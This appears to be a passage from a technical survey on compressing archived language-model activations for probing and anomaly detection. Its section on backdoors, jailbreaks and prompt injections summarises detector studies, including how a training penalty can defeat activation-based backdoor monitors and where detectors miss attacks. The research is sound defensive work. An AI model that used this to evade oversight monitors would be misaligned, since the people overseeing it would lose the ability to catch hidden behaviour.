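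In the example, an activation's squared length is about 5,040, and the anomaly adds 1 to the residual. The guarantee is therefore useful only if ε is below 0.0002, which would require a very large sketch. Sharan and colleagues argue that the bound is meaningful because a real anomaly's residual is a sizeable share of its squared length, but that share is under 1% for the quiet anomaly.

The guarantee is weaker for a random projection of the activations themselves. It only ensures that the error is small on average over all activations, so the method preserves most outliers but isn't guaranteed to preserve any particular one. This is a serious limitation for detecting rare dangers, because if one activation in 100,000 is anomalous, a method could score every anomaly wrongly and hardly change the average error. A much better guarantee isn't possible with so little memory. Sharan and colleagues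 prove that any algorithm that makes a fixed number of passes over the data, and estimates either score for every activation to within 0.1, needs working memory at least proportional to d.

In their experiments on real datasets, sketches a few times larger than k gave results comparable to the exact calculation. A projection to 256 numbers is about five times k when k = 50, so it would probably reproduce the top-50 Mahalanobis distance well. However, that score misses the quiet anomaly even on full activations.

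### Measurements on images

The best-known evidence against PCA in anomaly detection comes from industrial inspection. In *PaDiM*, Defard, Setkov and colleagues (2020) looked for defects in photographs of 15 kinds of objects and surfaces. For each position in the image, they took 448 numbers from a pretrained network and computed their mean and covariance over about 240 defect-free photographs. They then scored each position in a new photograph by its Mahalanobis distance from that mean.

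The AUROC for identifying defective pixels was 97.1% with all 448 numbers. Randomly selecting 100 of them gave 96.7%, while using PCA to reduce them to 100 dimensions gave 93.5%. At 200 dimensions, random selection gave 97.0% and PCA gave 95.7%. Defard and colleagues suggest that the directions with the highest variance may not be the ones that distinguish defects from normal images.

The small number of photographs probably matters too. A covariance matrix computed from 240 samples shows no variation in at least 209 of the 448 directions, so it has no inverse. Defard and colleagues solve this by adding 0.01 to the variance in every direction. In the directions without variation, their detector then works like a PCA residual. In the running example, adding 0.01 lowers the anomaly's effect on the Mahalanobis score only from 1.10 to 1.08 standard deviations, but adding 1 lowers it to 0.10.

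This experiment tested coordinate selection, not random projection, which mixes all the coordinates. Selection gave nearly identical results over ten repeats here, whereas it was unstable in the *SUOD* experiments. The results were probably stable because the network repeats much the same information across its 448 numbers, so losing any one of them does little harm.

More recent work supports the explanation that anomalies appear in quiet directions. *MaRS* (2026) describes a detector that computes Mahalanobis distances on residuals from medical images. Over 90% of the ordinary variance lay in fewer than a third of the principal components. On images from a different dataset, deviations relative to ordinary variance were 1.64 times as large in the low-variance components as in the high-variance ones. This effect is much weaker than in the running example, where the whole anomaly lies in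 a quiet direction.

*Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (Barusco, Borsatti and colleagues, 2026) compared Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors that learn about 15 product categories one after another. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of defects found with the share of flags that are correct, for one of the small networks used in the paper. PatchCore is a nearest-neighbour detector, and PaDiM-Lite uses each coordinate's variance but ignores correlations between them.

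| Detector | F1, defective images | F1, defective pixels |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, 30,000 stored patches | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| PaDiM, separate statistics for each category | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| PaDiM, one set of statistics for all categories | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| PaDiM-Lite, separate statistics | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| PaDiM-Lite, one set of statistics | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Pooling the categories into one mean and covariance clearly lowered performance, as expected for clustered data. Language-model traffic covers far more than 15 subjects, so the problem could be worse there. Ignoring correlations also lowered performance, and it would probably do more harm after a random projection. R spreads the high-variance directions over all its outputs, so each output has about the same variance, and dividing by those variances gives something close to a plain Euclidean distance.

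An operator who updates a Mahalanobis detector as traffic changes also has to combine the statistics correctly. An earlier version of PaDiM for continual learning averaged the inverse covariance matrices of the categories. Barusco and colleagues instead combined the covariance matrices, weighting them by sample size and correcting for differences between category means, and then inverted the result. With a larger network, this raised the AUROC for defective images from 0.56 to 0.90.

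### Backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections

On language models, the results for Mahalanobis detectors depend heavily on the threat. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests them on models fine-tuned to misbehave when the input contains a trigger. With a simple trigger, detectors based on activations had an AUROC above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. In a harder case, the Mahalanobis detector was close to chance even though the backdoor worked reliably, while the paper's own method, which doesn't rely on activation patterns, was nearly perfect. Whoever trains the model can also deliberately defeat activation-based detectors by adding a training penalty for triggered activations that differ too much from clean ones. Keeping the full activations would not help then, because the model no longer produces the difference that the detector relies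 on.

Nearest neighbours can also detect attacks when labels are available. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) takes the activation of a prompt's last token at a range of layers and finds the 3 to 11 most similar activations among about 65,000 labelled examples. The score is the share of those neighbours that come from malicious prompts, averaged over the layers. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar used validation data to choose whether to compress the activations with PCA. For text, they chose 64, 128 or 512 components, depending on the model, and for images they chose full activations in all three models.

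The version for Phi-3.5-Vision caught every image-based attack in the test but missed 39% of text jailbreaks and 32% of text prompt injections. Its false-alarm rate was 0.5% on text and 11% on images, although Azov and colleagues had set the thresholds to allow at most 0.1% on validation data. On Gemma-3, the detector caught nearly all the image-based injections from one benchmark and missed all 140 from another. A detector that classifies a prompt by the known examples it resembles can miss attacks unlike any of them, which is the main argument for also measuring distance from ordinary traffic.

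Azov and colleagues did not test random projections. They measured similarity by the cosine between activations. Randomly projecting the activations to 256 dimensions typically changes a cosine of 0.9 by about 0.01, which could reorder close neighbours but seems unlikely to turn a mostly malicious neighbourhood into a mostly harmless one.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) detects prompt injections without any examples of attacks. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, some with an inserted instruction to print a particular wrong answer. At each layer, a trained "lens" converts the activation into a prediction of the next word, and they recorded the log-probability of each answer option. For a four-option question, this reduces each layer's activation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 4,096 numbers to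 four. They then fitted a local outlier factor on clean prompts only. This nearest-neighbour method compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours.

On five classification tasks, the AUROC averaged 0.997 for models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.3-70B. Over all ten tasks, it averaged between 0.83 and 0.89, because detection was weaker on questions that test knowledge. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.80 on one set of school science questions and 0.67 on another.

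These results show that label-free detection can still work after extreme compression if the few numbers kept are the ones the attack changes. Pettyjohn and colleagues could choose such numbers because the attack aimed to change the model's answer, which it did on most questions. They also used the same wording for every attack, apart from the wrong answer. An operator who doesn't know what an attack will change can't choose the numbers this way, and would have to rely on a projection that treats all directions alike or on a stored residual.

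## Storage and computing costs of compression methods

Storing one layer's activations for a billion tokens takes 8.2 terabytes at d = 4,096 with 16-bit numbers. A random projection to 256 numbers of one byte each cuts this to 256 gigabytes. Keeping fewer numbers accounts for a factor of 16 in this 32-fold saving, and using fewer bits for each accounts for the other factor of 2. An operator could get the same saving by keeping more numbers at lower precision, which would often lose less of a weak signal.

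Interpretability researchers already store much larger datasets. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Google's Gemma 2 models, used about 110 terabytes for 8 billion activations from one point in the 9-billion-parameter model, and about 19 petabytes for all points in that model and the 2-billion-parameter one. Its successor required about 110 petabytes, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Reading back 8.2 terabytes at one gigabyte per second takes over two hours, while reading 256 gigabytes takes about four minutes.

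*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) saves space by keeping only some tokens and every sixth processing step, then projecting what remains to 1,024 numbers with a fixed matrix generated from a seed. *Circuit Insights* (2025) stores only the active features of a sparse dictionary, which takes about 500 bytes per token per layer.

### Cheaper random matrices

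A linear probe takes about 4,100 multiplications per token, and a dense projection to 256 numbers takes 256 × 4,096, or about 1.05 million. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so projecting one layer adds only about 0.013%, and projecting all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B adds 0.4%.

One way for operators to reduce this storage and computation is to use a sign matrix, whose entries are +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. Applying it requires only additions and subtractions, followed by a final scaling. Each entry takes one bit to store, for a total of 131 kilobytes in the running case. The sign matrix's error in squared lengths is never larger on average than a Gaussian matrix's.

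A sparse matrix also sets most entries to zero. If each entry is nonzero with probability q, and the nonzero ones are ±1/√(qm), the variance of |Ru|²/|u|² is

(2 + (1/q − 3)s) / m

Here s is the sum of the fourth powers of u's coordinates divided by |u|⁴. It ranges from 1/4,096, when the squared length is spread evenly across the coordinates, to 1, when a single coordinate holds all of it. With q = 1/16 and m = 256, the projection takes about 66,000 additions, and the typical error is 8.8% for an evenly spread vector but 22% if one coordinate holds 90% of the squared length. *CompAct* (Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues, 2024) found that sparse projections did about as well as dense ones for compressing activations during the training of a 60-million-parameter model.

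Keeping 256 random coordinates needs no arithmetic, but it gives poor estimates of squared length for vectors concentrated in a few coordinates. If one coordinate holds 90% of the squared length, the estimate is about 14.5 times the true value when the sample includes that coordinate and a tenth of the true value otherwise.

Rotating the vector first solves this, and a fast Hadamard transform does the rotation with little computation. It splits the numbers into pairs, replaces each pair a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, then pairs the results differently and repeats. For example, (10, 0, 0, 0) becomes (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) and then (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the same length. With 4,096 numbers, this takes 12 rounds of 4,096 additions or subtractions, about 49,000 in total.

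However, the same transform turns (5, 5, 5, 5) back into (10, 0, 0, 0). Randomly flipping the sign of each coordinate before the transform makes such concentration very unlikely in 4,096 dimensions. The largest coordinate after the transform is then typically about 6% of the vector's length, so keeping 256 random coordinates works about as well as a Gaussian projection.

The original fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform, by Ailon and Chazelle, ends with a sparse Gaussian matrix instead. *Sketching in Regression* (2026) gives the share of nonzero entries in this matrix as a constant times (log N)²/d for N points. If the constant is 1, a million points require about 190 nonzero entries per row, which adds about 49,000 operations at m = 256.

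Operation counts are only a rough guide to speed, because graphics processors are very efficient at dense multiplication. *GPU-Parallelizable Randomized Sketch-and-Precondition for Linear Regression using Sparse Sign Sketches* (2025) reports timings in which a Gaussian projection took longer as m grew, while a comparable fast transform took the same time at every m. Fast transforms are therefore most useful when m is large. A dense projection to the 8-number fingerprints used in reference checks takes only 33,000 operations, fewer than the Hadamard transform.

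### Fewer numbers or fewer bits

Quantizing a number to b bits means rounding it to one of 2ᵇ levels. Even one bit, which records only whether the number is positive or negative, can preserve much of a weak signal.

Suppose a coordinate has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a concept raises its mean from 0 to a small value μ. The chance that the coordinate is positive rises from 0.5 to about 0.5 + μ/√(2π). If the archive stores only the sign, as +1 or −1, the stored value has a mean of about 0.80μ and a standard deviation of about 1. The squared signal-to-noise ratio falls from μ² to about 2μ²/π, so one bit keeps about 64% of it. A well-chosen two-bit code keeps 88%, and a four-bit code keeps 99%.

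The table compares five ways to compress activations to 512 bytes per token, using a random orthogonal projection and a retrained probe. In the middle column, noise is equal in all directions and the concept has D = 4 before compression. The last column uses the anomaly-detection example, where 50 directions have a standard deviation of 10, the others have 0.1, and a shift of 1 along a quiet direction gives D = 10. The values in both columns are calculated, and those in the last column assume that rounding errors act as independent noise.

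| Numbers × bits | AUROC, equal noise | AUROC, 50 loud directions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 × 16 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 512 × 8 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 × 4 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 × 2 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 × 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

When noise is equal in all directions, storing more numbers at lower precision is always better here. When some directions are loud, rounding errors grow with the total spread of each coordinate. A probe can cancel the loud directions but not these errors, so one-bit storage hides most of the quiet signal. If the operator removes the loud directions before rounding, one-bit storage keeps a separation of about 8 out of the original 10.

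The rotation is also essential. If a concept with D = 4 shifts only one coordinate and the operator stores signs without rotating, the AUROC is just 0.75. Rotating spreads the shift over thousands of coordinates and makes it weak in each one, which is the condition for keeping 64%.

*Regime Change* (2011) found a similar trade-off when reconstructing sparse signals from a fixed number of bits. The error bound was lowest at about 7 bits per measurement when the signal had little noise, and at about 2 when it had more. In simulations with substantial noise, one-bit measurements matched or beat conventional ones with several bits.

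An operator can also apply an existing probe w to one-bit data without retraining it, provided the archive stores each activation's length. The probe's weights can stay at full precision. If rᵢ are Gaussian rows with standard normal entries, w·x is estimated by

√(π/2) |x| / m × Σ sign(rᵢ·x)(rᵢ·w)

In the earlier example with |x| = 100 and a true score of 5, the typical error is 2.8 with 2,048 one-bit projections, compared with 6.3 with 256 one-byte numbers. Both take 256 bytes, apart from the stored length. *Fast Quantized Johnson–Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2026) computes one-bit projections with Hadamard transforms. According to the paper, the outputs of a simple fast version depend on one another, so adding more may not reduce the error. Its method adds a preliminary spreading step.

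In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) measured the trade-off on five text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. At equal storage, more dimensions at lower precision generally did better for clustering, retrieval and sentence similarity. Classification scores stayed nearly the same under almost any compression. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the average classification score fell from 89.5 to 88.6 at 1/1,024 of the original storage. Retrieval, the task most like searching an archive for similar activations, was much more sensitive. After PCA and a random rotation, Qwen3-Embedding-8B kept 72% of its retrieval score at 0.1% of the storage and 96% at 1%.

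The rotation also seems to matter after PCA. Without it, adding principal components sometimes lowered performance at a fixed number of bits, probably because the components have such different scales. The classification tasks covered prominent properties such as sentiment and toxicity, so they provide little evidence about weak or rare signals.

### Tests on cached activations

The most direct evidence from language models comes from *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, November 2026), which compared 13 formats for storing the activations used to train SAEs. The test data were 20 million tokens from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, where each token's activation has 768 numbers and takes 3,072 bytes at 32 bits per number. Two formats used 16 bits per number. Three used 8, 6 or 4 bits with a single scale for each token, and three others also kept the 8 or 16 largest coordinates at 16 bits. Three "rotated"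 formats standardized each coordinate to the same mean and spread, then applied a random rotation. The last two were PCA and random projection to 256 numbers.

For each format, Yeung decoded the activations to full length and trained a new SAE on them. A feature of the original SAE counted as preserved if its activations correlated above 0.9 with those of some feature in the new SAE. As a baseline, retraining on uncompressed data with a different random seed preserved 23% of features. In a second test, Yeung ran the original SAE on the compressed data without retraining it.

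| Format | Bytes per token | Survived retraining | Intact in original SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (fp16) | 1,536 | 59.3% | 100% |
| Rotated 8-bit | 772 | 52.7% | 100% |
| Plain 8-bit | 772 | 46.6% | 100% |
| Rotated 6-bit | 580 | 45.9% | 100% |
| Plain 6-bit | 580 | 38.0% | 99.9% |
| Rotated 4-bit | 388 | 37.7% | 100% |
| 4-bit, 16 coordinates at 16 bits | 412 | 37.6% | 99.9% |
| Plain 4-bit | 388 | 16.0% | 36.7% |
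| PCA to 256 | 512 | 7.8% | 37.2% |
| Random projection to 256 | 512 | 2.8% | 4.6% |

Plain 4-bit storage fails because a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. If the largest coordinate is 100, the 4-bit levels are about 14 apart, and every value between −7 and 7 rounds to zero. Standardizing the coordinates fixes this. Yeung found that standardization alone preserved 38.0% of features at 4 bits, and adding the rotation made no detectable difference.

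The retraining percentages are meaningful only relative to the 23% baseline, because SAE training is extremely sensitive to small changes. Changing one value in a million by the smallest step that 32-bit storage allows reduced survival to 70.5%. The ranking of formats is more reliable. On two layers of Pythia-1.4B, rotated 4-bit storage preserved about 26% of features, above baselines of 15.7% and 18.4%, while plain 4-bit preserved only 2.8% and 0.8%. Ten times as much training on GPT-2 raised the baseline to 42.3% and rotated 4-bit to 46.3%, but plain 4-bit stayed at 16.5%. With another type of SAE, JumpReLU, the better formats were too close to the baseline to rank.

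Rotated 4-bit storage did far better than either projection, despite using fewer bytes. But this test puts random projection at a particular disadvantage. The usual reconstruction from 256 random combinations of 768 numbers recovers only a third of an activation's squared length on average, so the new SAE learned from badly distorted data. A probe can read the 256 numbers directly, without the reconstruction.

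Yeung also trained linear probes to classify sentiment and news topics and measured the cosine between each probe's direction and the direction of a probe trained on the original activations.

| Format | Sentiment, accuracy change (points) | Sentiment, cosine | News topic, accuracy change (points) | News topic, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (fp16) | +0.1 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Rotated 8-bit | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
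| Rotated 4-bit | +0.1 | 0.95 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| 4-bit, 16 coordinates at 16 bits | −0.8 | 0.78 | −0.2 | 0.94 |
| Plain 4-bit | −6.1 | 0.49 | −5.5 | 0.52 |
| PCA to 256 | −0.5 | 0.50 | −1.6 | 0.55 |

Retraining the probes on a different sample of the original data gave average cosines of 0.80 for sentiment and 0.77 for topics, so rotated 4-bit storage changed the probes less than resampling would. PCA barely lowered accuracy on sentiment but substantially changed the probe's direction, so the probe might behave differently on new traffic. Steering vectors built from the difference between class means hardly changed under PCA, with cosines above 0.999. This agrees with the earlier evidence that mean differences often lie mainly in the leading components.

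Yeung didn't test probes on random projections, include safety concepts in the tasks, or measure detection at low false-alarm rates. Reducing 768 numbers to 256 is also much milder than reducing 4,096 to 256.

Yeung compared SAEs trained on equal-sized caches, one holding 79 million tokens at 4 bits and the other 20 million at 16 bits. Both agreed equally well with SAEs trained on uncompressed data. The additional text did not measurably help, but in a safety archive it could include the rare conversation that an investigator needs. A smaller cache sped up training by at most 9%, so the main advantage of compression was saving space.

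At 4,096 numbers per activation, 4-bit storage would take about 2 kilobytes per token, or 2 terabytes for a billion tokens. This is a quarter of the 16-bit size but still eight times the 256-gigabyte budget. Meeting that budget would also require projecting each activation to fewer numbers, for instance 512 at 4 bits each.

### Combining principal and random directions

Li, Zhang and Fang (2026), in *PRAC*, keep the leading principal directions and randomly project the rest. With r₁ principal and r₂ random directions, the reconstruction multiplies the random part by (d − r₁)/r₂, which makes it correct on average. If Q is the squared length outside the principal directions, the expected squared error is

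((d − r₁)/r₂ − 1) × Q

In the example with 50 loud directions, combining 50 principal directions with 206 random ones gives an error of about 750, compared with 76,000 for 256 random directions. PCA with 256 directions has an error of 38, but it always leaves out the same part of the activation.

Li and colleagues designed PRAC for training, where that omission matters. A model being trained stores activations until it has computed the updates to its weights. If the stored versions always lack the same component, the updates always lack the corresponding part. PRAC avoids this, and it periodically redraws its random directions so that their errors average out. An archive uses one fixed matrix, so its errors don't average out this way, and a retrained probe can choose its own scaling. The reason to add random directions to an archive is to keep part of any concept that PCA would drop.

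The evidence for PRAC is all about training memory, and PRAC reduced total training memory by up to 36%. On a 350-million-parameter model, perplexity rose only from 18.77 to 18.92. However, PRAC kept 40% to 60% of the numbers in each activation, far more than the one-sixteenth kept in the running case. At the same size, the principal-only version learned slowly late in training, and the random-only version learned slowly early on.

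CompAct uses random projections alone. On a model of the same size, perplexity rose from 18.80 to 19.26 when Shamshoum and colleagues kept half the numbers, and to 21.91 when they kept an eighth. To save memory, CompAct regenerates R from a seed each time, but the operator of an archive should probably store R itself, since it takes only 2 megabytes at 16 bits and later software might generate different numbers from the same seed.

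Another hybrid keeps every dimension but gives the principal directions more bits. Tahmasebi, Pellauer and colleagues (2026), in *PLoQ*, build on a method that stores the top eighth of directions at 8 bits and the rest at 4, an average of 4.5 bits. In Llama-3.2-1B, they found that the top eighth held 83% to 97% of the squared length when fitted to the individual prompt, but 60% to 81% when fitted in advance.

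PLoQ therefore adds 32 directions estimated from each prompt. This lowered perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B from 6.34 to 6.17 at the same average number of bits. Tahmasebi and colleagues developed PLoQ for running models at low precision, but an archive could use the same idea. Storing 32 directions at 16 bits takes 262 kilobytes per conversation, or about 32 bytes per token for an 8,000-token conversation and far more for a short one.

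### Recomputing activations from text

Saved text takes about 2 bytes per token. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, reports that activations take 4,096 times as much space, and regenerates them during training instead of storing them. *Gemma Scope* stores activations because it calculates that storing them for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

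Storing activations makes more sense the more often the operator reuses them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports that caching activations is much more efficient when training reads them several times, although it has to compress them to avoid using several terabytes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which probed the image network ResNet-50, reports reading 6,000 stored examples per second but recomputing only about 100.

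Running an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes roughly 1.6 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, or about 11 hours on a processor that sustains 400 trillion per second. One run produces the activations for every layer, so an operator who expects to use the archive only once or twice may do better to store the text and recompute the activations, despite the calculation in *Gemma Scope*.

Recomputing activations doesn't reproduce them exactly either. Khatri found that they typically changed by 1% between batch sizes. In Yeung's tests, rotating activations and storing them at 8 bits changed them by 0.6%, while doing the same at 4 bits changed them by 10%. Storing activations at 8 bits may therefore be at least as accurate as recomputing them with a different batch size.

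An operator who keeps the text can also use a compressed archive to decide which tokens to recompute. Suppose a concept has D = 4, noise is equal in all directions, and the archive stores 256 bytes per token. To catch 90% of cases, a probe on 256 one-byte numbers would also flag 61% of harmless tokens for recomputation. With 2,048 one-bit numbers, it would flag 16%.
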